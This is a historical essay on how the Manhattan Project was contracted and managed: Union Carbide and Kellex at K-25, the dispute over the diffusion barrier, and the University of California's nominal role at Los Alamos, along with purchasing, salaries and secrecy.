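
| Task | Hanford | K-25 | Y-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | University of Chicago | Columbia University | University of California, Berkeley |
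| Design | DuPont | Kellex | Stone and Webster |
| Construction | DuPont | J. A. Jones for most of the plant | Stone and Webster |
| Operation | DuPont | Carbide and Carbon Chemicals | Tennessee Eastman |

### Four main contractors for one plant

Columbia's diffusion group had worked under a civilian research contract since July 1941, and on 1 May 1943 it moved to an Army contract. Its laboratories employed almost 1,000 people by 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Columbia University*. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, directed them.

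Kellex had overall responsibility for planning, engineering, design and development. It recruited staff from across American industry for this one job, and they returned to their old employers as they finished, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The Separation Of The Uranium Isotopes By Gaseous Diffusion*, a chapter of the Smyth Report. A company with such temporary staff could hardly run a plant for years afterward. J. A. Jones, a construction firm from North Carolina, signed its contract on 18 May 1943 and brought in about eighty subcontractors. The Manhattan District counted another ninety-six firms that supplied major equipment.

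Carbide signed on 18 January 1943, more than two years before the plant produced anything. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Percival Keith's Interview* (1965), Keith, the head of Kellex, recalled suggesting Carbide as operator to Groves, who favored DuPont. Keith may have exaggerated his influence, because James Stowers, the Army officer in charge of K-25, remembered that the District was already talking to Carbide when Stowers arrived.

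Carbide sent engineers to Columbia in December 1942 to judge whether the process could work. One of them, Lauchlin Currie, said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lauchlin M. Currie's Interview* (1965) that they thought it had a chance, and that they told the company that if it was going to take a major part in the war, this was probably a good place to do it. Stowers, however, thought that Carbide, like Kellogg and many of the suppliers, wanted to be able to withdraw quickly if the project failed and join in if it succeeded.

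Hiring the operator early gave Carbide's engineers time to learn the process, and they soon took part in planning and research. But they could not dictate the design. When George Felbeck, who led the project for Carbide, disagreed with Keith about where to put a cooler, he appealed to Groves. Groves asked Keith whether he had considered the objection. Keith said he had, and the cooler went where Keith wanted it. At Hanford, DuPont was responsible for both design and operation, so this disagreement would have been within one company.

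### Why the barrier mattered

Gaseous diffusion uses uranium hexafluoride, whose molecules weigh 349 units if they contain uranium-235 and 352 if they contain uranium-238. Gas passes through very fine holes in a barrier at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of its molecular weight, so the lighter molecules get through faster by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.0043. In practice, half the gas in each stage passes through the barrier and half goes back to the stage below, which reduces the theoretical gain to about 1.003.

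If each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by 1.003, it takes about 3,200 stages to get from natural uranium to 99 percent uranium-235. The Smyth Report gives roughly 4,000 stages for a realistic plant. Columbia's first experimental separation multiplied the ratio by only 1.0014, which would have required about 6,800 stages, so a poor barrier meant a larger plant.

The holes in the barrier could be no wider than about a hundred-thousandth of a millimeter, and they could not corrode open or clog. The barrier also had to withstand a pressure difference of one atmosphere and be suitable for mass production. K-25 eventually contained 7.5 million square feet of it, or about 170 acres.

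### The lace curtain

By 1943 Columbia's leading candidate was a plated nickel barrier named after two of its developers, Norris and Adler. It separated gas well but was brittle. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James C. Stowers's Interview* (1965), Stowers described the physicist John Dunning carrying an early Columbia sheet on the subway, wrapped in newspaper, to a staff meeting. Dunning said it was strong, but it broke in half when Stowers picked it up and gave it a little whip.

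The Army could not wait for a perfect barrier, so it chose Houdaille-Hershey, a firm that plated car bumpers, to make the Norris-Adler barrier in Decatur, Illinois, and work on the factory began.

In August 1943 the Army decided to accept partly enriched uranium from K-25 and leave Y-12 to finish the enrichment. This removed the most troublesome part of the K-25 plant, but *Downgrading K-25*, a page from an online history of the project, explains that even the lower enrichment target was uncertain without a barrier.

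Meanwhile, others were developing a rival barrier. Foster Nix of Bell Telephone Laboratories had made a stronger one from nickel powder, but only a few square inches at a time. Frazier Groff and Kenneth Merrill worked at Bakelite, a Union Carbide plastics company that knew how to fill plastic sheets with many kinds of powder. They mixed nickel powder into the plastic, rolled it into large sheets and burned the plastic away in a furnace, leaving porous nickel. Clarence Johnson, an engineer at Kellex, worked out how much plating would narrow the larger holes to the right size.

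Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the barrier. Currie, who worked for Carbide, gave most of it to Carbide, while Stowers gave it to Columbia and Kellex. The Nuclear Weapon Archive chapter divides it among Columbia, Kellex, Bell, Bakelite, Houdaille-Hershey and others, and adds that the Princeton chemist Hugh Taylor supervised the final version. The chapter's longer list is the most plausible, since the barrier combined Nix's powder, Bakelite's sheets and Johnson's plating.

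Keith called the Norris-Adler barrier a "lace curtain" and never believed anyone could build with it. After he saw a section of tube Groff had made, he asked Groves to meet him at Decatur on a winter Sunday. Groves brought Felbeck, and Keith brought Urey. Keith proposed dropping the Norris-Adler barrier entirely, although he thought this might mean scrapping as much as $11 million of construction. Urey "did not like any part of it," in Keith's words. Felbeck was more or less undecided and asked how they could throw away so much research. Groves sided with Keith.

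Currie dated the decision to January 1944. He was less sure than Keith that anyone had a replacement ready, and said at one point that they knew only that the old barrier would not work. Visiting British scientists had criticized the old barrier in December 1943 as too fragile and too inefficient, and Currie agreed.

Groves could not have settled the matter by physics. He had promised Keith a free hand, and Keith would be held responsible if the plant did not work. Urey was defending his own laboratory's barrier, so his objection may have carried less weight than his scientific reputation would suggest. Felbeck's hesitation is more surprising, because the new barrier came largely from his own company. But Keith is the only source for what each man argued that Sunday, and he gave his account after the gamble had succeeded.

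The division of work probably helped, because Kellex had not invented the Norris-Adler barrier and lost no prestige by rejecting it. If Columbia had been in charge of the whole plant, Urey could have kept that barrier for longer.

Little was wasted, because Keith's engineers found within weeks that they could use most of the Decatur equipment for the new barrier. Currie remembered only some poured concrete, while Stowers remembered a few machines already in place.

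The delay is harder to measure. K-25 began producing in March 1945, fourteen months after the decision, but much of that time would have gone into building the plant and testing it for leaks anyway. The factory at Decatur had to start again with a process that handled each sheet separately, and according to Currie its first real output came three weeks late. It then finished more than three weeks ahead of schedule. Overall, the barrier trouble probably delayed K-25 by months. The plant reached full operation on 15 August 1945, nine days after the bombing of Hiroshima. During the war it supplied only partly enriched uranium to Y-12.

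### Who coordinated

Kellex coordinated the engineering but had no authority over Columbia, Carbide or the suppliers. Stowers's office did much of the remaining coordination. He had twelve to fifteen officers, all reservists, and preferred men who had owned a business or worked in manufacturing or construction. They shared a New York building with Kellex, and Stowers attended the company's weekly staff meeting on the whole plant, so he could act on a problem without first having it explained to him.

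His officers also handled the equipment that the government bought directly. The government placed every order above $50,000 itself because Kellogg did not want to have to defend hurried decisions later. Stowers estimated the total at $150 million to $200 million. Each officer followed two or three contracts.

For example, the equipment maker Allis-Chalmers agreed to build the pumps in a new government-financed factory in Milwaukee, but it needed skilled staff from its main plant, where Army and Navy officers were waiting for equipment they had ordered. So Groves had to get the backing of the War Production Board, the agency that set industrial priorities. Production then stalled because the factory kept sending imperfect pumps back down the line. Stowers ordered it to ship every pump and had Oak Ridge repair the bad ones. Output eventually reached forty pumps a day.

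The system nearly failed at Decatur. Merrill had gone there from Bakelite to run production, but he did not know whether he was working for the Army, Houdaille-Hershey, Kellex or Carbide. He had to check every decision with Columbia, Kellex, Carbide and whichever Army officer was available. Groves sent Currie to help. When Currie asked whom he would report to, Groves answered, "Me, that's who." According to Stowers, the confusion ended when the Army put all production at Decatur under Carbide's supervision.

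Roosevelt played no part in this. Groves said in *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (Manhattan Project Voices) that he saw no reason to tell the President about the barrier, because "That was my problem to settle."

### Carbide takes over the Columbia laboratory

The research was gradually coming under industry's control well before any contract changed. In 1943 Urey recruited Taylor as his deputy at Keith's suggestion. Keith later said he had sent Taylor, without success, to stop the politicking at Columbia, where Urey and Dunning were rivals. Early in 1944 Currie arrived from Carbide as associate director, officially to help Urey with administration. In practice Dunning and four other division heads reported to Currie, who described Urey's contribution to the diffusion work as minimal. Currie had helped to displace Urey, so this judgment should be treated with some caution, but he also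 said the two got along.

Carbide took over the laboratory from Columbia on 1 March 1945, according to the Smyth Report. The Manhattan District's history dates the transfer a month earlier. The dates may differ because the university needed time to hand over.

Carbide now ran the plant, supervised the making of the barrier and managed the research. K-25 had started with divided work and was moving toward Hanford's arrangement, with one company responsible for most of the process. The timing made sense, because the Army gained from having several groups try while nobody knew which barrier would work, but once the plant was running, it mainly needed research on its daily problems, which its operator knew best.

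### Tennessee Eastman and a process from Berkeley

Y-12 divided invention from operation in a similar way. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley invented the magnetic process, and Tennessee Eastman, which had no background in nuclear physics, ran it at Oak Ridge. The company also made improvements of its own. The plant became much more reliable in the winter of 1944, which *Progress at Oak Ridge*, another page from the same online history, credits to better maintenance and chemical refinements that Tennessee Eastman introduced.

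By then Y-12, the magnetic plant, depended on the other uranium plants for some of its material. Nichols drew up a schedule for moving partly enriched uranium among Y-12, K-25 and a smaller thermal diffusion plant. The firms running the plants had no reason to work this out themselves, and the best plan for one plant could be bad for the others.

After the war, K-25 made most of Y-12 unnecessary. K-25's operators raised the enrichment of its uranium to 60 percent uranium-235 in July 1946 and to more than 93 percent in November. By December K-25 and its annex were making about as much weapon-grade uranium as they and Y-12 had previously made together. On 23 December Groves approved closing nearly all of Y-12's final enrichment units, which would help save more than $2 million a month, according to the Manhattan District's *Operation of K-25-27 Plant for High Concentration Production*.

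An owner of Y-12 would have had strong reason to fight this decision, but Tennessee Eastman had no capital in the plant to lose. Eastman left Oak Ridge in 1947, and Carbide took over Y-12 as well.

### From Chicago to Monsanto to Carbide

The Clinton Laboratories, built around the pilot pile at Oak Ridge, changed operators more often. Monsanto, a chemical company, replaced the University of Chicago in 1945 and decided to withdraw in 1947. The Atomic Energy Commission then chose Carbide, which took over in early 1948.

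The Department of Energy's *Research*, a chapter of the Commission's official history, reports that many scientists objected to the choice of an industrial contractor and took it as a sign that the Commission knew little about managing research. Most scientists assumed that only universities and private institutions could provide the right climate for basic research, and some despised large companies' insincere praise of it. Carbide promised to stress basic research, but few people at Oak Ridge believed that it could build a new national laboratory there, and some talked of resigning. Even the physicist Alvin Weinberg, whom the history calls indomitable, had little faith in the company.

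Carbide was only part of their complaint, and a university contractor would have inherited the other problems. The Commission had just moved reactor development to the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, taking away Oak Ridge's most exciting work. The remaining staff had an obsolete pile and crumbling wartime buildings. In March 1948 the Commission still had not chosen an architect for the new laboratory, and Carbide had not found a director.

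Despite these fears, the laboratory survived as Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Weinberg stayed and later became its director while Carbide held the contract. This counts against the claim that serious research could not survive under an industrial operator, though it does not prove that such an operator was the better choice.

### Why Carbide stayed

Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge until 1984, nearly four decades after DuPont left Hanford.

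Carbide's fee can't be the main reason it stayed, though it is the most obvious difference from DuPont, which received a dollar. The reported fee for K-25 was small for a company of Carbide's size. Tennessee Eastman also earned a fee but left, and DuPont later ran Savannah River for almost forty years for a token payment. The fee may have made it easier for Carbide's managers to justify staying.

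Carbide's other businesses offer a better explanation. Its National Carbon division had made graphite for the first pile in Chicago and, by Currie's guess, about 85 percent of Hanford's. It developed an even better grade after the war. Bakelite had helped make the barrier, and other divisions had worked on uranium ore. An atomic industry would buy things that Carbide already sold or was learning to make. DuPont had comparable skills but no plans to enter the field.

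Operating knowledge probably mattered more each year. By August 1946 K-25's operators had dealt with nearly every emergency on their list except a sustained chain reaction and a large air leak during a total power failure. They had written procedures for each one and corrected them after real accidents. When the whole plant lost power on 3 February 1946, for example, they needed about an hour to restart all the auxiliary equipment. This experience made Carbide more valuable to the government and made the work easier and less risky for Carbide.

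### Could the government have replaced Carbide?

A government that depends on its operator's knowledge may have to keep that operator even when its performance slips or its price rises.

The decision to make weapon-grade uranium at K-25 shows how quickly this dependence developed. The main danger was that highly enriched uranium might collect somewhere in the plant and start a chain reaction. A technical consultant to Carbide's plant superintendent wrote the main study of the risk. The District then appointed a safety committee of three: the director of Los Alamos, Felbeck from Carbide, and Keith, who had designed the plant. Two of the three were judging a plant they had helped to create. Outsiders who knew enough would have been hard to find, although Carbide had been running the plant for less than eighteen months.

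Even so, the Army did not simply follow Carbide's advice. In December 1946 the plant superintendent, Clark Center, reported that K-25 could keep producing at more than 93 percent, but warned that the test had been short and that he lacked good data on corrosion. The District attributed his warnings partly to the natural caution of a man responsible for one plant, and Groves, relying on Carbide's figures, decided to go ahead.

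Changes of operator elsewhere also weaken the argument. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford, and the Clinton Laboratories had three operators in less than five years. The government could replace operators because it owned the plants and much of the workforce could stay. Replacement was still disruptive, as the gloom at Oak Ridge in 1948 showed, and it required another capable firm that wanted the job.

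Carbide announced in 1982 that it would leave, and in 1984 it handed over operations to Martin Marietta, an aerospace company. After Carbide's forty-one years as operator, the government could still replace it, but needed about two years to do so, and Carbide had chosen when to leave.

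## The University of California at Los Alamos

By the end of the war Union Carbide's engineers knew K-25 better than the government did. The University of California, by contrast, employed the civilian staff at Los Alamos as its operating contractor, but until November 1943 none of the university's administrators knew that the laboratory was designing an atomic bomb.

### Why the Army hired a university

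In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at Berkeley, was in charge of research on the bomb itself, but nine universities and institutes across the country were doing the experiments he needed. His assistant, John Manley, traveled between them and complained that it was "just impossible to try to run a railroad that way" (Seidel 1992, *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*). The physicists could not discuss secret results by telephone, and they disliked writing letters in the middle of an experiment. By October the project's leaders had decided to bring the work together in one laboratory. In November they chose the site, a ranch school on an isolated mesa in New Mexico.

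The new laboratory mainly needed physicists, and most of the good ones already had war work. Groves told Robert Sproul, president of the University of California, that he was having trouble recruiting good people because civilian scientists were free to choose their jobs, and that a contract with the university was the best solution. Most recruits would be more comfortable working for a university than for the Army or a company.

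Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the magnetic process used at Y-12, both worked at the University of California. According to *Insuring the Bomb (1944)* (Wellerstein, 2012), the university agreed in December 1942 at their insistence, without knowing which state the laboratory would be in. Its administrators also had some experience with secret work, because the university was already running a San Diego laboratory with about 600 employees that did underwater sound research for the Navy. The distance to New Mexico mattered less because the Army would provide the site and buildings, and the university could do most of its share of the work from California.

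### The plan to put the scientists in uniform

Groves wanted the Army to run the laboratory, with the scientists as commissioned officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, refused to join a military laboratory. They could instead continue their important war work on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Military status mattered in practice because an officer, unlike a civilian, usually cannot resign over a disagreement with his superiors. Many other likely recruits had seen secrecy rules delay research on earlier war projects and did not want the Army to decide whom they could talk to.

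Groves and Conant set out a compromise in a letter to Oppenheimer of 25 February 1943, which the Manhattan District reprinted in its history of Los Alamos. The laboratory would first carry out experiments in science, engineering and ordnance "on a strictly civilian basis", under a contract between the War Department and the university. A second period, of large-scale experiments with dangerous material, would begin no earlier than 1 January 1944. The scientific and engineering staff would then be commissioned officers, though nobody who had joined as a civilian would have to accept a commission.

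On paper, the scientists had only delayed military control of the laboratory. Bacher accepted a job at Los Alamos but submitted a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military. Rabi never moved there, though he became an important adviser.

Groves did not carry out the second half of the plan, which was to put the staff in uniform. The Manhattan District explained that the difficulties it had expected from a civilian laboratory did not appear. That may be true, but Groves also had a good reason not to go ahead, because he would have lost Bacher and perhaps others in the middle of the work.

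Many of the laboratory's staff did serve in uniform. The draft was taking young technicians and scientists, so the Army assigned some of them to Los Alamos as enlisted men in its Special Engineer Detachment. Of the laboratory's 2,231 staff in May 1945, 1,109 were civilians and 1,055 belonged to this detachment. Most of the civilians were scientists, while the largest group of soldiers were technicians. The laboratory's personnel office decided what the soldiers worked on, but their promotions depended on their commanding officer. They also had barracks duties, which clashed with experiments that ran late into the night.

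### Contract W-7405-eng-36

The first document was a letter of 23 January 1943, in which Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development offered the university $150,000 for "certain investigations to be directed by Dr. J. R. Oppenheimer" up to the end of July. Groves had already chosen the site and the director, and Seidel concludes that the contract was something of an afterthought.

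Robert Underhill negotiated for the university as secretary of the Regents, its governing board. He met Groves and Oppenheimer on 13 February. He was worried because the project was outside California, and the Regents' finance committee told him to look into the possible liabilities. A week later, at a meeting in a New York hotel, he agreed to take the contract.

The formal contract, W-7405-eng-36, was with the Manhattan District. Seidel writes that the two sides entered into it on 15 April 1943, which may be the signing date, while the Manhattan District gives 20 April as the effective date. It was retroactive to 1 January and, like Kellogg's contract for K-25, covered work that had begun under a preliminary letter.

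The university did not work for profit. It returned about $1.25 million in overhead payments that it turned out not to need under its wartime contracts. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy on the University's Relations* (1996) quotes a later laboratory contract that describes the university's management as a public service "for no loss or gain."

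The table shows how the work at Los Alamos was divided.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the director | Groves |
| Research program | Oppenheimer and his division leaders, under Groves |
| Payroll, purchasing and insurance | The university, supervised by the Army's contracting officer |
| Salary scales | The laboratory proposed them; the Army's contracting officer could veto them |
| Housing, guards and the town | The Army's commanding officer |

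### When Underhill and Sproul learned the purpose

During the negotiations Underhill heard only that the project would never employ more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year. In February 1943 he got the Army to tell him that the laboratory was in New Mexico, because he could not buy insurance without knowing its location. He still believed that Oppenheimer was running a "scientific study in physics."

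In November 1943 Lawrence came to Underhill's office, locked the door and pulled down the curtains. He asked whether Underhill knew what they were doing at Los Alamos, and told him they were building an atomic bomb. Wellerstein suggests that Lawrence hoped the cautious finance officer would act faster if he understood how important the work was. Underhill could not tell the Regents what he had learned.

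The details come from Underhill's memory, but a message from early 1944 fits his account. In it, Groves told Oppenheimer which hazards he could describe to Underhill for insurance purposes, including radioactive materials, high explosives and poisonous uranium compounds. Groves would hardly have let Oppenheimer describe these hazards if Underhill still thought the laboratory was doing ordinary physics.

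Sproul did not know the laboratory's purpose and speculated in public that it might be making a death ray, which was close enough to the truth to get him into trouble. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert M. Underhill* calls Underhill the only university official who knew about the bomb. If that is right, Sproul probably learned the purpose when the government announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, although none of the accounts gives a date.

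"Official" here must mean an administrator, since Lawrence, Oppenheimer and other professors knew from the start. The university therefore had to trust its faculty to judge whether it should do the work.

### Oppenheimer's line to Groves

The university had no say in who ran the laboratory. Groves picked Oppenheimer in the fall of 1942 after the Military Policy Committee failed to suggest anyone else. Lawrence, the university's most powerful scientist, was appalled because he doubted a theorist could manage a large laboratory. He had wanted Edwin McMillan, a Berkeley physicist who had worked on radar.

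The letter of February 1943 made Oppenheimer responsible for the research and for secrecy among the civilian staff. A separate commanding officer was in charge of the soldiers, the guards and living conditions. Both men reported to Groves. Oppenheimer could also consult Conant for scientific advice, but the letter did not require him to report to anyone at the university that employed him.

Groves could therefore deal directly with Oppenheimer without going through Sproul. The Manhattan District described the university as "virtually unrepresented at the site" in matters of policy. Security rules kept the university's officers out of discussions of research and administration, and left them to handle only a narrow range of legal and contractual business.

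Oppenheimer made policy with a Governing Board of division leaders and senior administrators. The board set specifications for the bomb and reviewed progress, but for the first eight months it spent about two-thirds of its time on matters that a functioning employer would normally have handled, such as housing, transport and salaries. It once considered a request for a single pickup truck.

### Buying everything through Los Angeles

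The university did win one point in the negotiations. In February 1943 it insisted that staff it employed and chose itself handle all purchasing and payments, under the general supervision of the Army's contracting officer. Its purchasing office opened in Los Angeles on 16 March, and branches opened in New York and Chicago in April. The office was located far from the laboratory mainly for security, because a list of everything Los Alamos ordered could have revealed what it was making. Suppliers shipped to warehouses in Los Angeles and Chicago, where workers removed the original labels and sent the goods on.

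The three offices had about 300 employees at their peak. In an average month they bought 6,000 items for about $400,000. In May 1945, as the laboratory prepared for the first bomb test, they bought more than 10,000 items for over $1 million. Each request generated about sixty pieces of paper.

The buyers could not visit Los Alamos or know what it did. If a New York supplier had a question about a part, the question went from the New York office to Los Angeles, then to the procurement office at Los Alamos and then to the scientist, and the answer came back the same way. This was slow, and buyers could not always tell when they needed to ask. A manufacturer might offer a plastic part because metal was scarce. The buyer would see no problem and accept it, although the scientist cared about what the part was made of and hardly at all about its size or shape.

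Scientists complained that the Los Angeles office was full of inexperienced buyers. The university blamed the security rules, and the office performed fairly well by the contracting officer's figures. The scientists caused some of the trouble themselves. They were used to designing equipment, starting to build it, and then ordering the missing parts from a catalogue. One group did this with a special camera for the bomb test, then found that the lenses had to be ground to order and that nobody made the plate backs anymore. The government had to order the former manufacturer to stop its current production and make them.

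The arrangement still worked well enough to equip a laboratory from scratch during the war. The Manhattan District gave much of the credit to Dana Mitchell, a Columbia University purchasing expert who ran the procurement office at the site. But Mitchell worked for Oppenheimer and the buyers worked for the university's office in Los Angeles, so neither controlled the whole process.

### The business manager's odd jobs

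The university's main representative at Los Alamos was its business manager, J. A. D. Muncy. His office had only about 15 people by mid-1945, because housing was short and about 70 others did the accounting in Los Angeles. Muncy's office prepared the payroll. Pay for salaried staff rose from about $50,000 in June 1943 to $175,000 in June 1945, when hourly workers earned another $130,000.

At those rates, payroll and average purchases would have totaled about $8.5 million a year, not far above the $7.5 million Underhill had heard about in 1943. That total excludes soldiers' pay, construction and the bomb materials. The staff forecast was much less accurate. In May 1945 the laboratory had more than four times the promised 250 people, not counting soldiers.

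Muncy also had to stop outsiders from compiling a list of the staff. Scientists could not open accounts at the bank in Santa Fe, so his office cashed their checks. It reported their income to the state tax bureau under numbers instead of names. The emergency purchasing account was in Muncy's own name. It grew into the second largest at the bank, and charities wrote to him asking for large donations. After the bomb test, he used emergency funds to buy 88 cows that had apparently suffered radiation burns.

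The university and the Army also disagreed about ordinary matters such as attendance records. The university normally had supervisors certify each month that their staff had been present, noting any exceptions. The Army wanted more detail. The laboratory's managers thought it pointless to count half-days when scientists often worked far more than 48 hours a week without overtime pay. In the end, each employee reported his own absences.

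The university and the laboratory tried a series of commercial insurance policies, but none covered radiation injuries that might not appear for ten or fifteen years. The government then deposited $1 million with the university. With the government's consent, the university could pay up to $10,000 for an injury from one of the special hazards listed in a secret letter. This gave the staff some protection, but the limit was low for a crippling illness.

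### Salaries and houses

The university was the legal employer but could not set salaries. At first, Los Alamos used two pay rules. Scientists hired on the government's research scale were paid according to their degrees and how long they had held them. Others kept their previous pay, and professors with ten-month salaries received a proportionate increase for working all year. As a result, scientists from industry earned more than those from universities for similar work, and skilled technicians without degrees often earned more than the young physicists they worked for.

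In June 1943 the laboratory's new personnel director, the physicist Arthur Hughes, proposed a single policy that included regular raises. It needed the approval of both the university and the Manhattan District, which postponed it several times and approved it only on 2 February 1944. For its first year the laboratory had no system of promotion. Even under the new policy, salaries above $400 a month were virtually frozen.

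The contracting officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanley Stewart, could veto both the general policy and individual decisions. He worked in Los Angeles, where purchasing kept him busy, and he knew little about the laboratory's daily problems. The Manhattan District thought that either moving him to Los Alamos or creating a stronger personnel office would have solved the problem. Strengthening the personnel office eventually helped. When Hughes left in the summer of 1944, his successor took the job on the understanding that Stewart would use his veto only to enforce federal salary rules.

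The Army was responsible for housing, and the university could not promise a home to the people it hired. The original plan was for about 100 scientists, but the working population doubled roughly every nine months. When the first staff arrived in March 1943, builders were still working on the houses and laboratories. The university rented five guest ranches near Santa Fe for two months and paid the extra cost of about $7,000. In some cases Army engineers would not let scientists into a laboratory building until the engineers had formally accepted it from the construction firm, and the scientists could not have even a shelf moved before then. The housing shortage made it harder to recruit and keep staff throughout the war.

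### A legal shell or a protection for science

Seidel, a historian at Los Alamos, concluded that the university ran the laboratory "only nominally." The university supplied purchasing and personnel services but did not meaningfully direct the work. On this reading, it was a legal shell that let the Army hire scientists who would not have worked for the Army directly.

University leaders later claimed much more. According to Pelfrey's *History's Coils* (2018), two of the university's presidents, David Saxon and David Gardner, defended the contract during the Cold War by arguing that the university protected the scientists' independence, so the laboratory could give the government unbiased advice on nuclear weapons. *The University of California and Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a fact sheet from the laboratory's public affairs office, makes a similar claim and calls this independent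 environment the university's most important contribution. The laboratory published the fact sheet while the university was facing its first competition for the contract, so it had good reason to praise the university's record.

The university's own professors were more critical. In 1970 a faculty committee called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord." In 1996 another committee objected that secret research conflicted with free expression and that the university had not supported critics inside its weapons laboratories. Both committees were judging the university during the Cold War, when it knew what its laboratories did, unlike during the Manhattan Project.

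During the war, scientists at Los Alamos did have some real freedoms. They remained civilians who could resign, because they had refused to come on other terms. They could also discuss their work with one another more freely than scientists elsewhere in the project, because Oppenheimer's agreement with Groves put the director in charge of security inside the laboratory. At the university, Underhill and Sproul could hardly have defended the freedom of research they knew nothing about. When the university did stand up to the Army, it was over purchasing and its own liabilities.

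The wartime evidence therefore better fits the view that the university was a shell. But the shell was useful to the scientists as well as to Groves, because civilians needed a civilian employer. It is much less clear that the employer had to be the University of California, or a university at all. The Oak Ridge laboratory, for example, later survived under Union Carbide. The scientists at Los Alamos were protected mostly because Groves could not easily replace them.

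### Why the university stayed

Underhill was planning the university's withdrawal even before the bomb was finished. In March 1944 he told Oppenheimer to prepare for a "tapering off" of the project. The contract required the university to withdraw within months of the end of the war, and Nichols told Underhill to end it on 2 March 1946. But Congress was still arguing over who should control atomic energy, and the Army kept asking for more time.

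The laboratory was then losing staff, which made it a bad time to change employers. Many scientists were returning to their universities, and about 1,600 enlisted men were due for discharge. A water shortage in the winter of 1945–46 drove more people away. Norris Bradbury, a physicist and naval officer, had replaced Oppenheimer as director in October 1945. Groves had appointed him without consulting the university. The laboratory stopped paying for people's travel home to make them decide whether to stay, according to the Manhattan District. It also organized lecture courses for junior staff, which about 700 people attended.

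In 1946 Sproul said he would be very happy to "get rid of bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico." But he also wanted to keep Lawrence close to atomic energy, and the two wishes conflicted. Underhill gave notice that the university would leave on 30 June 1947. The new Atomic Energy Commission replied that the university was uniquely qualified to run Los Alamos and asked for another year. Underhill agreed but complained that the commission wanted to carry on "under the guise of the University of California."

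Lawrence meanwhile wanted the commission to pay $9.6 million for the Bevatron, a new particle accelerator at Berkeley. He had expected to get the money easily, but the commission's scientific advisers delayed a decision so that a rival laboratory, Brookhaven, could submit its own proposal. Underhill warned Sproul that some people thought it was time to break up the university's "atomic trust." He also expected the President to summon him to the White House and press the university to stay at Los Alamos. The Regents had always wanted to be relieved of the laboratory, he wrote, but they might now cooperate if doing so helped pay for the Bevatron. He wanted everyone to understand that "we are simply lending a name."

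On 9 January 1948 the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, told Sproul that the university could run Los Alamos simply as the commission's agent, an idea Lawrence supported. The university kept the contract and Lawrence got his accelerator. Pelfrey dates Sproul's reluctant five-year agreement to 1947, but Seidel's sequence is more convincing because he quotes the correspondence.

Unlike DuPont, which had left Hanford because it wanted nothing more from atomic energy, the university wanted the Bevatron, which the government was paying for. Pressure from Washington probably mattered too, but Underhill's letter makes it hard to see the decision purely as a public service.

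The university had no competitor for the Los Alamos contract until 2005. In a mail ballot around 1990, 64.4 percent of the 4,791 faculty who voted wanted to phase out the university's management of the weapons laboratories, but the Regents renewed the contracts.

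## Secrecy inside the contracts

The University of California ran the payroll of a laboratory whose purpose the university's president did not know. This was an extreme case of compartmentalization, the practice of restricting information to the people who need it for their work. Under the Manhattan District's regulations, employees could receive information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much of it as their jobs required. They also had to work in small teams that did not inspect or discuss one another's work, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history from the National Counterintelligence Center.

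The civilian agency that started the bomb program had applied this policy mainly to research. The Army extended it to purchasing, construction and plant operations, so it affected almost every contract.

### Buying in disguise

A government purchase normally begins with a public description of what the government wants, so that firms can compete to supply it. Roosevelt had already freed the Army from advertising for bids, and secrecy would have ruled out advertising for parts of the plant anyway. The Army instead chose firms by reputation and personal inspection. Nichols described one such choice, for the K-25 pumps, in the 1965 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He and Marshall first visited another company, whose managers talked about overwork, nervous breakdowns and suicides. Nichols shook his head on the way out, Marshall agreed, and they went to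 Allis-Chalmers.

The Army still used competitive bidding when the goods it was buying revealed nothing about the project. It ordered houses for Oak Ridge about a thousand at a time and took bids from six to eight builders.

The District broke up the blueprints for secret equipment so that no one person could learn much about the whole plant. It required manufacturers to make an item in one place and assemble it in another. When the plants were ready to start, their managers had to divide orders for raw materials among several suppliers to hide what the materials were for. These measures added paperwork and freight, which the government paid for under cost-plus contracts.

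Splitting the orders increased the number of suppliers, but very few firms understood a whole plant. Giving DuPont the entire job at Hanford also meant the Army had to tell fewer outsiders about it.

Nichols also bought uranium secretly. Officials at Lend-Lease, the program that supplied America's allies, wanted to ship some to the Soviet Union. Nichols asked them where they could buy it and said he would then tell them whether they could have a permit. As soon as they named a seller, he bought the uranium himself, then told them they could try to buy it.

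The Manhattan District admitted in its history of Los Alamos that people there had carried out many transactions orally and destroyed some of the records they did make. This protected the project's secrecy but made it harder to check later what the government had agreed to pay for.

Security officers also investigated how contractors recruited and what they wrote in letters. They reviewed the stock registration statements that companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because a company that described its new work to investors might reveal the project. When a contract ended, the officers took back the secret papers or made sure the company could protect them.

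Secrecy also made it hard for contractors to defend themselves in public. In the spring of 1943, DuPont was trying to house thousands of Hanford workers in towns where the Army's land purchases had already angered people. Local newspapers and officials criticized the company, which could not tell them what the plant was for. Matthias and his staff spoke at local service clubs to answer rumors.

### Clearing the staff

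The Army cleared everyone at Los Alamos before they started, which often took a long time. But Groves cared about usefulness as well as loyalty. Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance when Groves made him director. He had given money to causes that the Communist Party supported, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. On 29 June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have connections with the party. Groves ordered his clearance in July anyway and called him "absolutely essential to the project."

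The Army accepted a similar risk when Nichols cleared James Franck, a physicist and Jewish refugee from Germany who could not get clearance in the usual way. Nichols reasoned that Franck would at least be loyal in a war against Hitler.

### Told what but not why

According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, relatively few people in DuPont's workforce had full knowledge of the work. Engineers and supervisors knew what they had to do but not why. Draftsmen and construction workers knew nothing about the purpose, and the future operators would know nothing about it either.

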